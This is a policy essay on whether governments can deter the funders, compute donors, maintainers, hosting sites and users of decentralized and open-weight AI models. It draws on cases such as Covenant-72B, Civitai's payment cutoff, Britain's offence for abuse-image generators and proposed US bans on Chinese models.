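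If American companies refuse to sell computing power to a customer, that customer can look abroad. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, with less than 2% of that capacity in the largest data center. The chips come from far fewer suppliers, though. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), the Decentralization Research Center found working alternatives in most parts of the industry but not in chip manufacturing or frontier-scale training.

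Export controls can work even if cloud companies are easy to replace. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which advanced chips companies may sell to China. The restrictions threaten sellers with punishment, but they work more like denial for a would-be developer, who cannot get enough good chips. Kryś and colleagues expect the controls to remain useful and suggest also focusing them on memory and the equipment that links chips within a machine. The controls do much less to stop people who already own suitable graphics cards.

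### People who lend computers for tokens

Covenant-72B's participants were more like professional suppliers than volunteers, because they used expensive machines and expected tokens in return. Their reward depended on how much their updates improved the model that day, so they had little reason to care whether the project eventually succeeded, like a smuggler paid in advance. To deter them, a government would have to make participation risky or the reward less valuable.

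The project had some participants in reserve. On average, about 24 submitted updates in each cycle, and the validator used updates from about 17. Some of the others may have sent poor or copied work, so they may not all have been ready replacements. At one point, participation was lower than planned, and the team extended the training schedule. If half the participants had been too frightened to continue, the rest might have needed twice as long, but each still had a complete copy of the model and could have carried on.

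Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor suggests that withholding tokens can work against a project's developers too. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending token payments to Covenant's projects and secretly keeping control of the network. Steeves responded without addressing the accusations. If Dare is right, the network has a leader whom a government could threaten, even though it is supposed to have nobody in charge.

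Even so, others took over the part of the network that Covenant had used. In April, BlockEden.xyz described plans for a trillion-parameter model there. The model that appeared in August was much smaller, with 8.6 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* explains that participants competed for 70 days to improve the current best model, each using whatever data and computers they liked. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 contests. The resulting model averaged 62% on 11 tests, compared with about 58% for Covenant-72B.

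This is better evidence of replaceability than Pluralis-8B's daily departures, because the network lost its most prominent team and still produced a stronger model within about four months. Compute donors are also harder to deter here because if one competitor drops out, the next one can still improve the current best model. But Covenant left over a dispute, and nobody had threatened its successors with prison. A legal threat to everyone on the network might have had a very different result.

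### What would the law forbid?

The donors Levey described could look up which groups the government had designated and stop paying them. Nobody publishes a comparable list of forbidden AI models, and it is generally legal to fund an open-weight model or lend computing power to one. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. To deter donors, a government must first specify what they may not support. If it makes vague threats instead, cautious people will avoid projects that nobody wanted to stop, as banks avoided innocent charities.

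It is also unclear how many of these projects governments should want to stop, whereas they should not give al-Qaeda a second chance to buy explosives. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad overall, but they note that it could give more people access to AI, make private data useful without sending it to a large company, and prevent a few firms from gaining too much power. They add that intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized models stay far enough behind the frontier for defenses to keep up.

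The most sceptical view that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses is Mueller's, who calls AI computing "just distributed computing". On this view, governing it would require control over distributed computing in general, which is unrealistic at best. The objection is strong against policing every home graphics card but weaker against rules for the largest runs, which need chips and money that few people can supply.

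With a limit on training compute, funders and donors would at least know what to avoid. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of that. A limit low enough to cover it would also have covered Marin, whose donors and developers have let the public watch the training from the start.

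## Could the maintainers and users of decentralized AI be deterred?

Besides money and computers, a decentralized AI project needs maintainers to write the code and run the training. They also review other people's changes and publish the model. Users download it, and some alter it. A government can easily find most maintainers because they usually sign their work, but it has little hope of finding most users, who may keep a copy on a laptop and never contact the project again.

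### What do maintainers have to lose?

Maintainers hold a project together much as leaders hold a militant group together. They decide which changes to accept and control the accounts used to publish the model, and their reputations attract donors. But probably few of them would go to prison for a language model. Like ordinary suppliers, they have skills they can sell elsewhere, and many have an employer who wants to avoid trouble. They also rely on accounts at GitHub and Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, and either company can close an account without a trial.

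In the decision rule, a maintainer therefore has a high C (the harm of punishment), and q rises quickly once a law forbids the work. B, the value of success, varies more among maintainers. Some strongly believe that no company or government should control AI, and some hold tokens that could make them rich.

Frightening a few people could badly disrupt a project for a while. Marin had ten full-time staff when it launched its largest run, and some widely used software depends on even fewer people. For years one volunteer maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool in most versions of the Linux operating system. A helper spent more than two years earning the volunteer's trust and then hid a back door in the tool, which an engineer discovered in 2024. A maintainer who quits under pressure may likewise hand the project over to someone worse.

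Over time, maintainers are easier to replace than a group's leaders, because anyone can copy public code and continue the work, as others did after Covenant AI left Bittensor. The replacements may also live abroad. In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) counted contributions to major AI software and found that Americans, Chinese and Europeans build it together. They also found that MindSpore, which Chinese developers built almost alone, seemed to be progressing about as fast as PyTorch, its international rival. If an American threat made every American maintainer quit, the work would probably slow but not stop.

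### How much does the law ask of maintainers?

The European Union's AI Act treats open models leniently. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers who publish the weights and other basic information under a free license are exempt, unless they charge for the model or it poses systemic risk. Exempt developers still need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of the training data.

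Training Covenant-72B took more than 10²³ operations, the threshold above which the European Commission's guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose, so Covenant AI would have some duties in Europe but not the heaviest ones. It is less clear whether earning tokens from a model counts as charging for it. The developer can also be hard to identify. In the competition that followed Covenant's departure, successive challengers improved the model, and the act was not written with that kind of authorship in mind.

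The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, creates a role for "open-source software stewards." *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) explains that these are foundations, nonprofits or companies that support an open-source project without directly selling it. *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (European Union, 2024) requires a steward to document a cybersecurity policy that encourages developers to write secure code, fix vulnerabilities and report them voluntarily.

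The threat behind these duties is mild because stewards, unlike manufacturers, face no administrative fines, according to heise's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Some projects have no steward, and OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* notes that not every project needs one. Maintainers who sell software for profit face a greater threat because they count as manufacturers, while people who accept donations without making a profit do not, according to BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026). Reporting duties for manufacturers began in September 2026, but most of the act takes effect in December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

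American state laws mostly concern much larger models. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires them to publish information about the model and report serious safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest companies. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, the same year. Covenant-72B would have needed about 200 times as much compute to reach California's threshold, and Marin's planned run about 37 times as much.

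None of these laws gives the maintainers of today's decentralized models much reason not to publish. They mostly require paperwork, and a maintainer can avoid punishment by doing it.

### Nobody can recall published weights

Suppose a maintainer deletes a model after 1,000 people have saved a copy, and each of them has a 1% chance of uploading it again. The chance that nobody uploads it is about one in 23,000. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from its Hugging Face page, and other users soon uploaded copies again.

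Legislators have faced this problem too. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Open-source developers objected that they could not shut down other people's copies, and the bill's sponsor limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control.

A threat to a maintainer can therefore prevent the next version, but people can still use the versions already released. How much this helps depends on the type of harm. An old model becomes less useful for cyberattacks as defenders use newer models to find and fix flaws. However, a model that makes realistic abuse images remains just as harmful even if nobody improves it.

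Advocates of more caution in publishing models argue that the decision must come before release, since nobody can correct a mistake afterward. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American AI developer reported in September 2026 that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committee also describes breaches at several large South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

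These examples support caution about publishing, but they also show how little time one country might gain by deterring its own maintainers. If an American project had withheld a model like Mythos Preview, a foreign project would have published something similar roughly five months later. That could be enough time to fix many software flaws, though someone else would still have to persuade or threaten the holdouts.

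Users are also protected because a model's release cannot be reversed. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, but it can only withhold later models and cannot take back the ones American companies have already downloaded.

### Hosting sites and payment firms

Most people find models through a few websites, which link maintainers to users. These sites have offices, bank accounts and customers, so a government or a supplier can threaten them more easily than it can threaten maintainers or users. In 2025, payment firms threatened Civitai, a venture-backed site for sharing image-generation models, where users could buy a currency called "Buzz" to generate images. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* describes how people used Civitai's models to make pornography of real people without their consent. Many of these models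 are small add-on files that enable a larger image model to draw one particular person.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Spring | Civitai bans depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also stops people from earning money from content showing real people and makes that content harder to find |
| May 20 | Civitai announces that its card processor is cutting it off anyway |
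| May 22 | Civitai announces a ban on all models and images of real people |
| May 23 | Card payments stop |
| October | Civitai brings back card payments on a separate site for nonsexual content |

Civitai's first restrictions followed pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Those restrictions did not satisfy the processor, and Civitai said in its *Policy Update* (2025) that the wider ban was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Civitai also attributed the ban partly to new AI laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so payment pressure may not fully explain it.

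Civitai gave in for much the same reason that banks gave in to the Treasury. It could not easily do without card payments, and no single kind of model was worth that much to it. Other sites faced the same pressure. In July, Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted models for pornography and for depicting celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025).

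The threat changed what Civitai hosted, but it did not destroy the models. Civitai let their uploaders keep access for a short time. Users organized on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 there.

Even so, the ban may have prevented some harm. Someone who already knew about the archive could still get a model, but a teenager who wanted a fake picture of a classmate could no longer search Civitai for instructions and examples. Nobody seems to have measured whether people made fewer images as a result. A useful study would compare downloads of the same models before and after the move.

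The pressure also affected harmless work. Civitai's ban covered any real person "regardless of context or rating", so it removed a model for drawing a politician in a cartoon along with one for making pornography of an actress. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes similar complaints after payment firms put pressure on Itch.io, a site for independent games. A card processor can just end a contract, while a court would have to explain why it forbade a particular model, and the maintainer could appeal. But people whose faces appeared in fake pornography had waited a long time for anyone to act, and the processors acted faster than most legislatures.

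Civitai eventually compromised by moving ordinary card payments to a site without sexual content and keeping its original site open with other ways to pay (Civitai, 2025). For material that remained legal and within Civitai's rules, the threat mainly changed where people could find it and how they paid.

### Which users could a government threaten?

Like sympathizers, users are numerous, and most have done nothing wrong. But unlike sympathizers, who help a group, users may give a project nothing. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they used. The Treasury's usual tools work by stopping payments, and there are none to stop when users get the models for free.

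Some users are also closer to attackers than to sympathizers, because they cause the harm themselves. Deterring a fraudster who uses a model prevents a fraud, even if losing one user doesn't affect the project.

Individuals, businesses and people who modify models have different stakes. An individual can go to prison but is hard to find. A business has contracts and auditors, and its employees might report it. Someone who modifies a model may need technical skill, but if removing safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars, many people can take his place. European law puts few duties on most modifiers. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third as much computing as the original training.

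Governments and legislators have proposed very different threats to these users.

| Measure | People it threatens | What they could lose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offense, 2026 | People who make, adapt, possess or supply AI tools for child abuse images | Up to five years in prison | Passed, but not in force in late August 2026 |
| US Senate bill, 2025 | People who import Chinese AI technology | Up to 20 years in prison | Not enacted |
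| House chairs' proposal, November 2026 | Companies doing federal contract work or running sensitive infrastructure | Government business or permission to use the models | Recommendation |

### Britain's offense for abuse-image generators

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will criminalize making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program, file or service for creating child sexual abuse images. The images were already illegal, but the specialized models were not. According to the government's factsheet of the same name, offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some make large profits by selling the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, discovered a webpage linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

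The law covers only tools that a person made or adapted for abuse images, so a general image model that somebody could misuse does not count. According to the factsheet, the offense will not criminalize AI developers. An honest maintainer can therefore avoid punishment, as effective deterrence requires. A person has a defense if he proves that he received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that he did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect.

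The act also covers unincorporated associations, so a decentralized project could not protect its organizers just by not registering as a business. If an association commits the offense, a person who helps manage it and consents to the offense is guilty too. Hosting sites are not liable if they did not know about the tool and remove it promptly once they learn of it.

Sellers are probably the easiest to deter, because they want money and have to advertise. Buyers who already have abuse images risk prison for having them, so another offense adds little to C. The threat of prison might matter more to somebody who has a model but has not used it yet, though police would still have to find a file on a private computer.

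There is no evidence yet on whether the threat works. The act became law in April, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some of its provisions took effect in June. In late August, the government's legislation site still marked *Child sexual abuse image-generators* as not in force. A companion offense covers people who make or supply tools for faking intimate pictures, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on it in October.

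Even a narrow ban can frighten people trying to help. Because creating abuse images is illegal, developers could not test whether their models would produce them without legal risk. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government announced that ministers would be able to authorize AI developers and charities to run such tests. Other laws against possessing dangerous models would probably need a similar exemption for safety researchers.

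The United States might not be able to copy the ban on possession. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects privately keeping AI-generated abuse images at home if the images show no real person. Judge John Lee, who wrote the ruling, seemed uneasy with it and invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the older cases behind it. The ruling covered only images, but if the Constitution protects keeping the image, prosecutors may struggle to punish someone merely for keeping the model that made it.

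### A Senate bill against Chinese AI

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model that rivaled OpenAI's o1, and American technology stocks fell. Within days Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. It would have banned imports of AI technology "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China".

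TechInformed (2025) reported that anyone who downloaded DeepSeek R1 could face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or $100 million for a company. That is partly right. The bill never mentions downloading, so a court would first have to decide that downloading a file counts as importing it. If the court did, a person who deliberately broke the import ban would face export-control penalties, including up to 20 years in prison. The $100 million fine is in another part of the bill, which covers joint research with Chinese institutions.

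A threat this broad would probably deter hobbyists but not criminals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user values avoiding prison at $2 million and thinks the chance of being caught is one in 5,000. The expected loss from keeping the model is $400. A hobbyist who gets $200 worth of enjoyment from the model would delete it, but a fraudster who expects to make $50,000 with it would keep it unless he thought the chance of being caught was above one in 40.

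Gupta and Reddie opposed the bill because it would also have damaged American research. The bill's definition of AI covered practically all software. PyTorch and other basic tools contain code from Chinese engineers, and nobody can easily separate code by its contributors' nationality. Sharing code publicly could count as an export if a Chinese university downloaded it. Large companies might be able to check who downloads their code, but students and small startups could not. The US government also uses a lot of open-source AI.

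They also doubted that the government could enforce the bill, because the teams responsible were already "threadbare". With so little enforcement, people might have learned that the severe penalty was almost never imposed. Gupta and Reddie thought Congress was unlikely to pass the bill without major changes. In AGORA, a database of AI laws, the entry *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as proposed but not enacted.

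### Would contractors give up Chinese models?

The November 2026 proposal is much narrower. The Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). In 2025 the House Select Committee on China had already proposed banning federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. MeriTalk reported that members of both parties also introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would restrict agencies' own use of such models.

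The latest inquiry shows how much some businesses rely on these models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months.

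A contractor with a lot of government business would probably comply. If it saves $1 million a year by using a Chinese model and earns $10 million a year from federal contracts, it should switch if it thinks the chance of losing the contracts is above 10%. A company without federal contracts or sensitive infrastructure would have no reason to switch, and neither would most individuals. That limits what the proposal can achieve, but it also spares people whom the government has no good reason to threaten.

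Enforcement would be difficult because anyone can modify and rename a model. The chairs therefore proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Gupta and Reddie note that the government had required similar lists for ordinary software since 2021 and still struggled to trace where code came from. A contractor might not know that one of its suppliers was using a Chinese model. But a contractor who did know, unlike a hobbyist, would risk a fraud case by lying about it.

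The case for banning these models is also weaker for some uses than for others. The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, but they also worry about hidden flaws and dependence. USCC's *Two Loops*, a paper from a congressional commission on China, argues that widespread use of open models in factories and robotics produces data that helps China improve them. That argument applies less to Airbnb, which keeps its copies on American servers.

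Businesses chose Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) therefore asked whether American companies had an alternative to expensive or closed American models, and the chairs called for a national effort to build open ones. Open American models would make the threat of losing contracts more effective. If the contractor saved only $100,000 by using a Chinese model instead of an American one, a 1% chance of losing its contracts would be enough to make it switch. But criminals could download the American models too, and the developers couldn't recall them, just as Zhipu can't recall its own.
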